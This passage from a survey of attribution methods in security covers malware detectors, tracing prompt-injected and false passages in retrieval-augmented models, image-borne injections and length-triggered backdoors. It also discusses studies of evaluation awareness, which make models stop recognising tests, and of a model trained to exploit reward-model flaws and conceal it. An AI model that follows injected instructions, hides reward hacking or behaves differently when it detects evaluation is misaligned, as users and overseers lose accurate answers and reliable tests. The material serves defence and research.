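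Melis and colleagues first compared apps within each detector. On the older apps, the correlation between the evenness of gradient times input scores and resistance to the attack ranged from 0.47 to 0.80. On the newer apps, it was as low as 0.18 for one detector. The plain gradient could not be used for this comparison in the four linear detectors, because it is the same for every app. They then compared the detectors with one another, and those with more even scores caught more malware under attack. But five kinds of detector is a small sample, and one of them, Sec-SVM, was designed to have both even weights and resistance.

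A correlation across models does not show how well one particular model resists attack. Suppose two linear detectors both spread their scores perfectly evenly, giving each of ten features in an app 0.1, and raise an alert when the total is 0 or above. If no weight in the first detector is below −0.1, an attacker has to add at least 11 features to evade it. If the second has a weight of −2 on a feature that the app lacks, adding that feature is enough to evade it.

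Two malicious apps that Melis and colleagues use as illustrations also go against the trend. Sec-SVM's scores had an evenness of 73 percent for the first app and 63 percent for the second, but evasion took 31 added features for the first and 39 for the second. Measuring evenness takes little computation, so it may help a developer decide which of many candidate detectors to examine first. Testing the chosen detector's robustness still requires attacking it and confirming that the altered features correspond to a working app.

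### Usefulness to analysts

For *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) read more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and classified 75 of them. In 58 percent, the aim was to help users such as analysts make decisions, but researchers had run user studies in only 14 percent of cases. Nadeem and colleagues also warn that some designs expose explanations to attackers, who could use a list of the features behind an alert to decide what to change.

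Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in another review titled *SoK*, ran attribution methods with Captum and Quantus and showed the results to security experts. In one test, a detector had flagged a sequence of ten events in a computer log as anomalous. Three methods gave the highest score to the first event, the routine receipt of a block of data, while others scored it as evidence against an anomaly. An expert with more than ten years of experience thought this event should not have ranked highly, and wanted to know how certain each method's ranking was.

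The methods also differed in how they ranked features for a PDF malware detector with 99.6 percent accuracy. A second expert would have used only the methods that ranked the average position of images as the most important feature. Bhusal and colleagues call the usability of these methods "very poor". They consulted only one expert on logs and one on malware, which is weak evidence about analysts in general, though the complaints seem reasonable.

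The second expert's way of choosing a method is risky, because a faithful explanation will also look wrong when the detector relies on an artefact.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The older finding about stability still holds. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues compared methods on five security datasets in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026). On PDF malware, the top ten features from two runs overlapped by 12 percent for LIME, 17 percent for SHAP and 38 percent for LEMNA, while Integrated Gradients and occlusion returned the same list each time. LEMNA was still the slowest of these, taking 2,297 seconds on the PDF test set, compared with 11 for Integrated Gradients.

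The sparsity ranking from the 2019 study was not reproduced in 2026. In the 2019 study, Integrated Gradients scored 0.858 for sparsity on PDF malware and LEMNA scored 0.727. In 2026, LEMNA produced the sparsest explanations of PDF malware, with a score of 0.970 against 0.904 for Integrated Gradients.

In a 2026 test, the researchers replaced the features each method ranked highest with random values and checked whether the prediction changed. Occlusion, which Warnecke and colleagues had not tested, did best. Yet Bhusal and colleagues had identified occlusion as the method that missed the familiar signs of a malicious PDF. The two studies used different networks, and the 2026 test measured the features' effect on the detector, while Bhusal and colleagues measured agreement with what experts know about malware. The 2026 test is the better guide for a tester who wants to know what the detector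 uses.

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) describes a problem that the 2019 criteria do not cover. If SHAP fills in absent features from other files, it can combine the header of one Windows program with the byte statistics of another, and the result may not resemble any real program. SHAP can instead fill in values that typically occur with the remaining features, but then it can credit features that the detector never uses. Suppose a detector uses only one feature, and $m - 1$ others carry exactly the same information. Whichever of the $m$ features comes first in an ordering reveals the output and gets all the credit. Each comes first in $1/m$ of the orderings, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit.

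To test this, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of 20 features to a dataset of Windows programs, and the originals lost 49.5 percent of their SHAP credit, close to the predicted half. They say they held the detector fixed, but they also discuss how the decision trees selected between originals and copies, which implies they retrained it. In that case the new detector may have used the copies, and their SHAP credit would have been correct, though the proof does not depend on the experiment.

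Newer vulnerability detectors may share VulDeePecker's reliance on irrelevant code. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, scaled each line's attribution score $r_l$ to between 0 and 1 and compared it with $g_l$, which is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}.$$

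The two best detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93 out of 1 (F1 balances missed flaws against false alarms). Their alignment with Integrated Gradients was only 0.10 and 0.08. In one function, the flaw was an unsafe call to `strcpy`, but a detector gave a high score to a harmless `memcpy`. Its training set had 766 vulnerable examples with `memcpy` and 36 with `strcpy`.

The low alignment is weaker evidence than it seems. If the one vulnerable line scores 1 and 20 other lines score 0.45 each, the alignment is $1/(1 + 9) = 0.1$, even though the vulnerable line ranks first. The vulnerable line may also depend on others, such as one that sets a buffer's size. Pintore and colleagues did not test whether editing the high-scoring lines changed the predictions. *VISION* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a detector's attributions centred on the error code EPERM instead of the unchecked input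 that caused the flaw. Training on counterfactual examples made the detector rely more on the real flaws.

Language models can now write explanations that are easier to read than a list of scores. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), one reviewer rated 205 of 210 explanations by GPT-5.4 fully correct, and a second rated 209 fully correct. However, the reviewers checked what the explanations said about the code, and a correct description of a flaw may be unrelated to why a separate detector flagged the code.

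For malware and vulnerability detectors, attribution has mostly supported claims about which features of a given input triggered an alert. For the better methods, deletion tests on the detector's input also support these claims. The artefacts suggest that the detectors have general weaknesses, but a tester still has to build working files that exploit them. None of these studies used attribution to show tampering, and a sensible-looking list of features does not show that a detector is hard to evade.

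## Tracing a language model's output to injected text

Language models often answer from text that neither the user nor the operator wrote. In retrieval-augmented generation, an assistant searches a source such as the web or a company's files, copies the passages it finds into its prompt and bases its answer on them. Anyone who can place text in those sources can try to control the answer. In a prompt injection, that text contains an instruction, such as a line of white type in a research paper with an instruction to AI reviewers to write a positive review. A knowledge corruption attack may use only a false statement.

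When a language model has given a wrong or harmful answer, an investigator may want to find the passage that caused it. This is easier than searching a model for unknown weaknesses because the investigator already knows which output to explain. If the cause is in the context (the text in the model's prompt), there are a limited number of passages to check, and the investigator can delete a suspicious one and run the model again. This requires a copy of the context, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the context usually disappears with the request unless the operator logs it.

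### Searching a long context with TracLLM

A context of 11,200 words, cut into passages of 100 words, has 112 passages. Captum can treat each one as a feature, but estimating 112 Shapley values takes a long time when every run of the model has to read thousands of words. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, save time by scoring groups of passages and discarding most of the context early. The output they explain is the probability that the model gives the same answer again. The investigator chooses $K$, the number of passages to report, which is normally 5. The search then has four steps:

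1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups. With 112 passages, this gives 8 groups of 14.
2. Score each group as if it were a single feature.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split the remaining groups in half and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

In this example, the software never scores more than 10 groups at once. For each random ordering in a Shapley estimate, the model reads about 1,200 passages, compared with 6,328 if the software scored all 112 passages separately.

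TracLLM runs the search with three scores. The first is the probability of the answer when the group is the only context. The second is the drop in probability when the software removes the group. The third is a Shapley estimate from 20 random orderings, which averages only the largest 20 percent of the increases in probability. The software doubles each passage's removal score, then takes the highest of the three scores as the passage's final score.

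Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search never discards a responsible passage in two idealised cases: when any one of the responsible passages is enough to produce the answer, and when all of them are necessary. In both cases, a group with no responsible passage has a Shapley value of 0, and a group with at least one has a positive value. If there are at most $K$ responsible passages, at most $K$ groups have positive values, so step 3 keeps all of those groups. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and an answer that either appears or does not, while the software estimates Shapley values and uses the probability of the answer.

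The TracLLM paper tested its method mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt injection tests used 100 documents from each of three collections, with the same instruction to give a particular wrong answer inserted at five random places in each document. The knowledge corruption tests planted five false texts per question in a large database, from which the system retrieved 50 texts. The table gives results for one dataset from each set of tests, MuSiQue for prompt injection and HotpotQA for knowledge corruption. Precision is the share of the five reported passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of all malicious passages that the method reported.

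| Method | Injection: precision / recall | Injection: seconds | False texts: precision and recall | False texts: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 / 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Removing one passage | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 / 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| LIME | 0.72 / 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
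| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |

A recall of 0.77 is close to the maximum of about 0.82 for a method that reports five passages. Documents have about six malicious passages on average, because some inserted instructions straddle two passages.

Scoring each passage alone identified injected instructions as well as TracLLM did, and took about a hundredth of the time. But the test suited that method, because every copy of the instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself. When the researchers inserted only one copy, scoring passages alone found 84 percent of the malicious passages, and TracLLM found 93 percent.

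### Two passages with the same instruction

Removing one passage at a time did poorly for the same reason that covering two identical stickers one at a time does. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long they have to return a coat. The correct answer is 30 days, but an attacker has put the same instruction in two of the retrieved passages, A and B: answer that the shop accepts no returns. The model gives this false answer if it reads at least one of them. Let $v$ be 1 if the false answer appears and 0 if not. The removal scores are

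$$v(A, B) - v(B) = 1 - 1 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v(A, B) - v(A) = 1 - 1 = 0 .$$

An investigator who removed one passage at a time would conclude that neither A nor B caused the output. Removing both together changes the output from 1 to 0, which shows that the passages caused it.

An attack can also need both passages. In one of Wang, Zou and colleagues' tests, one passage gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea" and another told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Removal works well here, and scoring each passage alone fails:

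| Score for each of the two passages | Either one is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 1 | 0 |
| Removing the passage | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On the attack with Bob's phrase, TracLLM found 95 percent of the malicious passages, while scoring each passage alone found 14 percent. This difference is a good reason to combine the scores.

Shapley values handle both cases in principle, but an estimate from a few orderings can miss copies. If five copies are each enough on their own, the first one in an ordering gets all the credit. The chance that a particular copy never comes first in five random orderings is $(4/5)^5 \approx 0.33$, so the estimate should find about two thirds of the copies. The Shapley test on injected instructions used five orderings and had a precision of 0.68. With 20 orderings, the chance of missing a copy falls to about 1 percent.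 Measured precision rose to 0.95, but each document took 1,876 seconds.

Removing every possible pair would reveal A and B, but 50 passages make 1,225 pairs, and the method would fail again if there were three copies. Removing all the highest-scoring passages together is more practical. With three copies per document, removing TracLLM's top five lowered the attack's success rate from 77 to 3 percent on MuSiQue. With ten copies, the researchers removed five passages at a time and repeated the search until the answer changed, which took 2.11 rounds on average.

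### Attention weights and AttnTrace

TracLLM takes minutes per answer because it runs the model on many versions of the context. In *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers use numbers that the model computes anyway. For each token it produces, a language model assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each contributes to the model's internal representation at that point. The weight of token $j$ is

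$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_i}},$$

where $\beta_j$ measures how well token $j$ matches the current one. The model does this many times in parallel in every layer. A simple way to score a passage is to average these weights over all layers, all output tokens and all tokens in the passage. On the MuSiQue injections, this had a precision of 0.77.

AttnTrace improves on the simple average by averaging only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. It does this because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often punctuation, and the weights on the rest are mostly noise.

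The second change deals with copies of the same instruction. The weights add up to 1, so passages with the same instruction split the weight between them. If $m$ tokens match the output equally well, none can have a weight above $1/m$. AttnTrace therefore scores a random 40 percent of the passages, repeats this 30 times with new samples and averages the results. In the shop example, B is missing from about 60 percent of the samples that contain A, so A does not have to split the weight with its copy in those samples.

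AttnTrace had a precision of 0.99 on the MuSiQue injections and took 21.7 seconds, compared with 0.94 and 403.7 seconds for TracLLM. On the false texts in HotpotQA, it had a precision of 0.95 and took 8.1 seconds, compared with 0.80 and 135.3 seconds for TracLLM. It also did about as well as or better than TracLLM when two passages jointly caused the answer.

Attention weights are not available for closed models such as GPT-5, so Wang, Geng and colleagues gave the same context and answer to Llama 3.1 8B and used its attention weights instead. With three injected copies, this method found 92 percent of the malicious passages, and removing the top five passages lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60 percent to zero.

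The AttnTrace paper also reports a test on an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to write a positive review. GPT-4o-mini recommended acceptance, and AttnTrace gave its highest score to the segment with the instruction. But an attention weight does not measure what the model would have written without that segment. To show that the recommendation depended on the instruction, a tester would have to delete the instruction and ask for the review again.

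An attacker might try to write instructions that work but receive little of the model's attention. Wang, Geng and colleagues searched for such text using an optimiser with full access to the model, and AttnTrace still ranked the malicious passage first in every successful attack. This is encouraging, but another search method might find text that is harder to trace.

### Instructions hidden in images

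Attackers can also hide instructions in pictures. Models that accept images convert them into a sequence of tokens, and pixel changes that people barely notice can make the model output a sentence the attacker chose. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) blanked out a short run of image tokens at a time, moving along the sequence. The attack still worked at most positions but often failed when the blanked-out run covered certain narrow stretches. It therefore depended on a few tokens, even though the attacker had altered the whole picture.

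A quick way to look for these tokens is to compute the gradient of the log-probability of the model's first output token with respect to each image token. Zhang and colleagues argue that this fails when the attacker's sentence starts with the same word that the model would have used anyway, such as "I". Suppose the model chooses between only two first words, with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, and gives the first a probability of $p$. Then

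$$\nabla \log p = (1 - p)\,(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2).$$

If $p$ is 0.99, the gradient is only 1 percent of the difference on the right, and the attack may work entirely through later words.

Their theorem states that, under these conditions, the gradient for the attacked image equals the gradient for the clean image plus a term of order $\varepsilon$, the size of the change to the image tokens. They conclude that the model's ordinary preference for the first word outweighs the attack's effect. The theorem does not quite establish this, because when the model is almost certain of its first word, the clean gradient is also close to zero, and the extra term could be just as large as that gradient. The theorem also requires small changes, while some of the attacks they tested had no size limit.

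Their alternative uses $h$, the list of activations in the last hidden layer from which the model predicts its first word. The score of image token $e_j$ is

$$s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j} \|h\|\big\|,$$

which measures how strongly the token affects the length of $h$. A second theorem says that this ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient for the attacker's whole sentence. It assumes that the change in $h$ with the most effect on the later words points along $h$ itself, which need not be true in a real model.

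In the experiments, the new score gave a modestly better defence than the first-token gradient. The software blanks out the 5 percent of image tokens with the highest scores. When the first words matched, 30.91 percent of attacks still succeeded with the first-token gradient and 24.55 percent with the new score. When they differed, 0.91 percent succeeded with either method. On JPS, a published attack that steers the start of the answer, the success rate was 31.54 percent with the first-token gradient and 20.19 percent with the new score.

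Blanking out tokens also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, from 62.3 to 56.8. Attackers who knew about the defence raised their success rate from 0.91 to 19.09 percent in one setting. Because the software blanks out tokens in every image, a blanked token does not show that the image contained an attack.

### Innocent passages and scattered attacks

TracLLM and AttnTrace report a fixed number of passages, so they include benign ones whenever there are fewer malicious passages than that number. With one injected instruction per document, TracLLM's precision was 0.24, so on average nearly four of the five passages it reported were benign.

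An innocent passage can also have a real influence on the output. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which act through tools such as banking software. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the account number comes either from the user's request or from a legitimate tool. They built 24 matched cases that differed only in the source of such a value, and used a removal-based score to compare the influence of the user's request with that of outside text. In all 24 cases, the score looked more like an attack when the value came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than switching to an action the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

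The score correctly indicated influence, since the transfer did depend on the tool's result. To decide whether a passage is malicious, an investigator has to compare its content with what the user wanted.

A passage can also contain innocent text alongside the attack, so *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) narrows the search to the characters responsible. The software masks a suspicious phrase in the logged prompt, leaves the surrounding text in place and runs the model again.

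Another approach is to look for text that resembles an injected instruction, whether or not it affected the answer. *PromptLocate* (2025) does this with a trained detector and reports much better results than attribution methods. On the long MuSiQue documents, however, Wang, Geng and colleagues found that it flagged an average of 1,173 tokens, of which about 1,093 were clean. Such a detector can also flag an instruction that the model ignored, and it will miss a false statement that contains no instruction.

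Attackers can make the search harder by spreading an instruction over several passages. When Wang, Geng and colleagues split each instruction into four pieces, AttnTrace's top five passages included 77 to 87 percent of the malicious ones, depending on the dataset. Reporting ten passages raised the share to between 88 and 98 percent, but more than half of the ten were not malicious. The researchers had to leave out the user's instruction to make these attacks work, so the test was somewhat artificial.

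### Using the result as evidence

After any method flags a passage, the investigator needs to rerun the model without it, usually more than once. If an attack works in 60 percent of runs and the investigator removes the wrong passage, the next answer still has a 40 percent chance of being normal, but five normal answers in a row would happen only about 1 percent of the time. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies the same idea to agents by rerunning them many times from a chosen step and comparing the rates of bad outcomes. Repetition is necessary even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because a hosted model's answers can still vary.

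The investigator also needs a comparison without the attack. On HotpotQA, with three false texts per question, the wrong answer appeared in 68 percent of cases, which fell to 19 percent once the five passages TracLLM ranked highest were removed. But it also appeared in 17 percent of cases with no false texts, so most of the remaining errors probably did not come from false texts that TracLLM missed. Removing other passages of similar length would show whether almost any deletion changes the answer.

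Asking the model which passages it used is a poor substitute for these tests. In one experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly cited 88 percent of the false texts, but only 50 percent when each text also included an instruction not to cite the passage.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat attribution as an indicator, not as proof of causation, and to consider that there may have been no attack. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the context included a joke from Reddit. A correct traceback would lead to the joke, but its author was not attacking anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also give little weight to findings from a substitute model. The GPT-5 result is stronger because the researchers checked the effect of removal on GPT-5 itself. An investigator can run the same check only while the provider still offers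 the version that gave the bad answer.

An investigator who has logged the context and rerun the model repeatedly can reasonably conclude that a passage caused an answer, but not that the model is generally vulnerable to such text or that anyone tampered with the model. If the passage contained the trigger for a planted backdoor, removing the passage would also restore the normal answer, even though the fault would be in the weights. If no deletion changes the answer, it may come from the model's training, which the investigator can check by asking the same question without any context.

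## Attribution followed by intervention in language models

Deleting an injected passage is a good way to test whether it caused a wrong answer, because the suspected cause is in one place. Other causes are harder to locate. A backdoor can be triggered by the length of a prompt rather than by any particular word, and a model's tendency to give harmful answers may come from its training and not from the prompt. In such cases, researchers have used attribution to find a possible cause, then changed the prompt or the model's internal activations to test it.

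### A trigger that is not a word

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with backdoors triggered by prompt length. One was a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that sorted news articles by topic. It worked normally on short articles but almost always answered "World" when the input had 90 tokens or more.

Wen and colleagues ran Captum's Integrated Gradients on a model triggered by text length and, for comparison, on one triggered by the word "cf" at the start of the text. With the word trigger, the scores were concentrated on "cf". With the length trigger, no single word stood out, and the scores were higher around and after the point where the text crossed the length limit. Wen and colleagues show one example attribution map for each trigger and treat the scores as correlational, not as evidence of a cause.

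The second map was unlikely to reveal the effect of length, because Integrated Gradients scores each token but not the length of the prompt. Suppose a model outputs 1 for any prompt of at least 90 tokens and 0 for a shorter one, and the prompt has 100 tokens. Deleting any one token leaves the output at 1, so every token gets a removal score of 0. Shapley values computed by deleting tokens are 1/100 each, since the tokens are interchangeable. If the software replaces tokens instead of deleting them, the length never changes and every score is 0. All these scores are correct, but none would show a tester that the output depends on length.

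A tester who did not know the trigger might see the higher scores near the end of the article and suspect the last sentence. Replacing that sentence with another of the same length would leave the answer at "World", but cutting enough words from anywhere in the article would change it.

To find out what the model was responding to, Wen and colleagues changed how it received the text. A language model gets a position number with each token. Gemma uses these numbers in such a way that the attention between tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ depends on the distance $m - n$. Adding the same number $c$ to every position leaves all distances unchanged, but multiplying every position by $k$ stretches them:

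$$(m + c) - (n + c) = m - n, \qquad km - kn = k\,(m - n).$$

They made both changes to articles of 30 to 60 tokens without altering a word:

| Position numbers | Share of articles answered "World" |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24.2% |
| All raised by 40 | 24.2% |
| All raised by 80 | 24.2% |
| All doubled | 81.7% |
| All tripled | 100% |
| Unchanged, but with real articles of at least 95 tokens | 100% |

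The 24.2 percent is the share of articles that were about world news. The other rates fit the idea that the model responds to distance. In a 90-token article, the first and last tokens are 89 positions apart. Doubling the positions takes an article past that distance only if it has at least 46 tokens, while tripling them requires only 31. However, Wen and colleagues report these rates only for the backdoored model. Stretched positions are unusual inputs, and testing a clean model would have shown whether they make "World" more likely even without a backdoor.

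In another test, they added 50 dummy tokens to a 50-token article and set the model to ignore them. The share of "World" answers stayed at 26.7 percent whether the dummy tokens came before or after the article, so sequence length in memory was not the cause. They also trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell long inputs from short ones from the model's activations. The classifiers' AUC fell to 0.90 in the late layers of a clean model but stayed at 1.0 throughout the backdoored one. An AUC of 0.90 is still high, so a tester without a clean copy to compare would learn little from these classifiers.

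The interventions narrowed the cause to the distances between tokens that the model attends to, which the attribution map could not have done. But the researchers already knew that the trigger was length. BAIT, which did well on the TrojAI-style backdoors with fixed responses, did not detect these models. STRIP mixes each input with other text and checks whether the answers become suspiciously uniform. It worked only when the added text happened to push the input past 90 tokens. Wen and colleagues suggest testing similar prompts at a range of lengths, which is easy but requires someone to consider length as a possible trigger.

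### Which words make a prompt look like a test

A model that can tell a safety test from ordinary use might behave better during the test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used Integrated Gradients to look for the words that give a test away. They showed two models, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium, 300 texts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models had to answer with one word, and the output to explain was

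$$F(x) = z_{\text{Evaluation}} - z_{\text{Deployment}},$$

the difference between the two words' scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The baseline was all zeros, and the software took 50 steps from it to the input.

Multiple-choice markers and stiff, formal wording pushed Phi-3 Mini towards "Evaluation". The top 5 percent of tokens held about 70 percent of the total score in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 percent in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches surface patterns while the larger one uses more of the context. The scores alone don't establish this, because noise would also spread the scores across more tokens. A more direct test would have compared the effect of removing the top 5 percent of tokens from each text with the effect of removing the same number at random.

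Instead, they compiled the high- and low-scoring phrases into a dictionary and gave it to a language model, which rewrote test prompts to look like real use. They combined this with steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. Their vector came from the average difference in activations between contrasting answers to questions about whether the model was being tested. The table gives the share of 200 prompts that each model stopped classifying as evaluations:

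| Model | Rewriting | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 15.5% | 76.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 25.5% | 63.0% |

Rewriting clearly changes the classification, but this is weak evidence that attribution found the right words. The rewriting model was also instructed to remove all testing language, replace generic names with realistic ones and imitate formats such as an email. Rewriting might have worked about as well without the dictionary, and Singh and Chaudhary don't report that comparison. It worked slightly better on the two models the dictionary came from (53.8 percent on average) than on the other four (45.5 percent). This would be expected if the dictionary helped, but six models are too few to tell. Mudrakarta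 and colleagues, by contrast, used phrases made of low-scoring words as a control in their question-answering experiments.

The models were also classifying a text on request. A model might use different cues, or none, when nobody has brought up testing.

### How faithful token scores are

The map for "cf" shows that Integrated Gradients can pick out a word trigger, but one example is little evidence of how faithful its scores are on other prompts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared eight attribution methods with random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two open models from 2024.

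They first had to repair the test. An existing measure keeps each word $i$ with a probability equal to its score $s_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, and blanks out the rest. It then checks how close the model's prediction stays to the original:

$$\frac{\max(0,\ D_0 - D)}{D_0},$$

where $D$ is the distance between the original prediction and the new one, and $D_0$ is the distance when every word is blank. A method that hands out high scores freely keeps more words and therefore does well. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and got only 0.089.

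Huang and Chan replace each score with $s_i^{\alpha}$ and choose $\alpha$ separately for each text and method so that the new scores average a fixed share $\pi$. For example, if two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.01, $\alpha = 1/2$ gives 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The words' ranking stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words.

With this correction, the attribution methods did better than random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the methods misjudge the most important words or the models need more context to do the task. Either explanation is discouraging for a tester who plans to look at the five highest-scoring words in a prompt. However, the result comes from tasks such as judging reviews and continuing biographies, where the evidence is usually spread over many words, and a trigger such as "cf"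 is much easier to find.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, report an even worse result for Integrated Gradients. They joined an irrelevant story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question, then subtracted the score on the story from the score on the relevant words in the science passage. For Integrated Gradients, the difference was between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so it gave more weight to the story than to the relevant words.

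There are two reasons to be cautious about this figure. First, Pramanik and colleagues say the scores for each text add up to 1, so a method with no negative scores cannot get more than 1 on this measure. Their own method has no negative scores but gets 4.25 to 5.10, so the published numbers must be on some other scale. Second, the questions are about facts such as where photosynthesis takes place. A model may have already learned the answer and make little use of the passage, in which case a faithful method should not highlight it.

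### Scoring internal features instead of words

If a model gives harmful answers to many unrelated questions, the words of any one question explain little. Attribution can score the model's internal activations instead, but these are lists of thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a list $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

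$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero for any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

In OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), the aim was to find the features behind a particular kind of bad answer. One could set each feature to its average value in turn and record how much less likely the bad answer becomes, but their autoencoders typically have 2 million features. They therefore estimate all the effects from a single gradient. Let $L$ be the model's loss on the answer (minus its log-probability), $g$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activations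 $a$, and $\bar a$ the average activations over many prompts. Then the loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta L_i \approx -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The second factor is how far the activations lie above average in the feature's direction. Returning them to the average means moving by minus that distance, and $g \cdot d_i$ is the slope of the loss in the feature's direction. If the slope is −0.5 and the distance is 4, the loss should rise by $(-0.5) \times (-4) = 2$, which would multiply the answer's probability by $e^{-2}$, leaving about 14 percent of what it was.

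Many features make any fluent answer more likely. To filter these out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a good answer that the same model had given to the same prompt, computed the same estimate for it, and subtracted that from the bad answer's estimate. A feature with an estimate of 2 for the bad answer and 1.9 for the good one has a difference of only 0.1. They averaged these differences over many pairs and selected the 100 features with the largest averages.

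The estimate is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer with a different baseline, so it too can miss a feature where the loss is flat. The calculation also leaves out the part of the autoencoder that decides whether a feature is active. Because 2 million directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, a feature can get credit for the effect of a nearby active one. The 100 listed features are therefore candidates to test.

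The researchers tested it on two models. One had learned to give false health information and had become harmful in other ways too, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. They had 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second. They then steered the models with the features, suppressing each feature in the misbehaving model or adding it to a separate, well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of the features changed the behaviour more than randomly chosen features typically did.

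The comparison method selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and the well-behaved one. In both cases, more of the features selected by attribution could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Attribution also needs only the suspect model, while the comparison method needs a closely related model without the fault. This is probably the more important advantage for someone who has received a single model from a supplier. The tester still needs examples of the bad answers, so attribution is for explaining known faults, not finding unknown ones.

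The same feature ranked first in both cases. It was active in heated political writing, and adding it to a well-behaved model raised harmful answers by 53 percent and undue endorsement by 40 percent. Adding a feature shows that it can cause a behaviour, but a strong push towards inflammatory language might make almost any model misbehave. Suppressing the feature in the misbehaving model is better evidence that it helped cause the original misbehaviour.

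### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how they work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps between prompt and answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a "replacement model" in which 30 million features replace the layers that process each token separately. They kept the original model's attention patterns and added error terms to correct for what the features failed to reproduce.

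An attribution graph has these features as its nodes. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. With the attention patterns held fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of such terms, so the graph describes the replacement model exactly. Whether it also describes Claude is a separate question.

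For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to "Austin". To test this path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is convincing because the graph could be used to predict the specific new answer, and not only that the answer would get worse.

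The case closest to a security audit used a different model, which its developers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the software that scores answers during training. It had also learned not to admit this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short prompts laid out as a conversation with an assistant. Without the conversation format, it was active in only one of the 100. The researchers drew graphs for three odd replies. One of these, to a question about law schools, could end with advice either to call the emergency number or to vote. All three graphs included this feature or related ones, and the researchers suppressed them as a check:

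| Odd behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem to a poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call the emergency number after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

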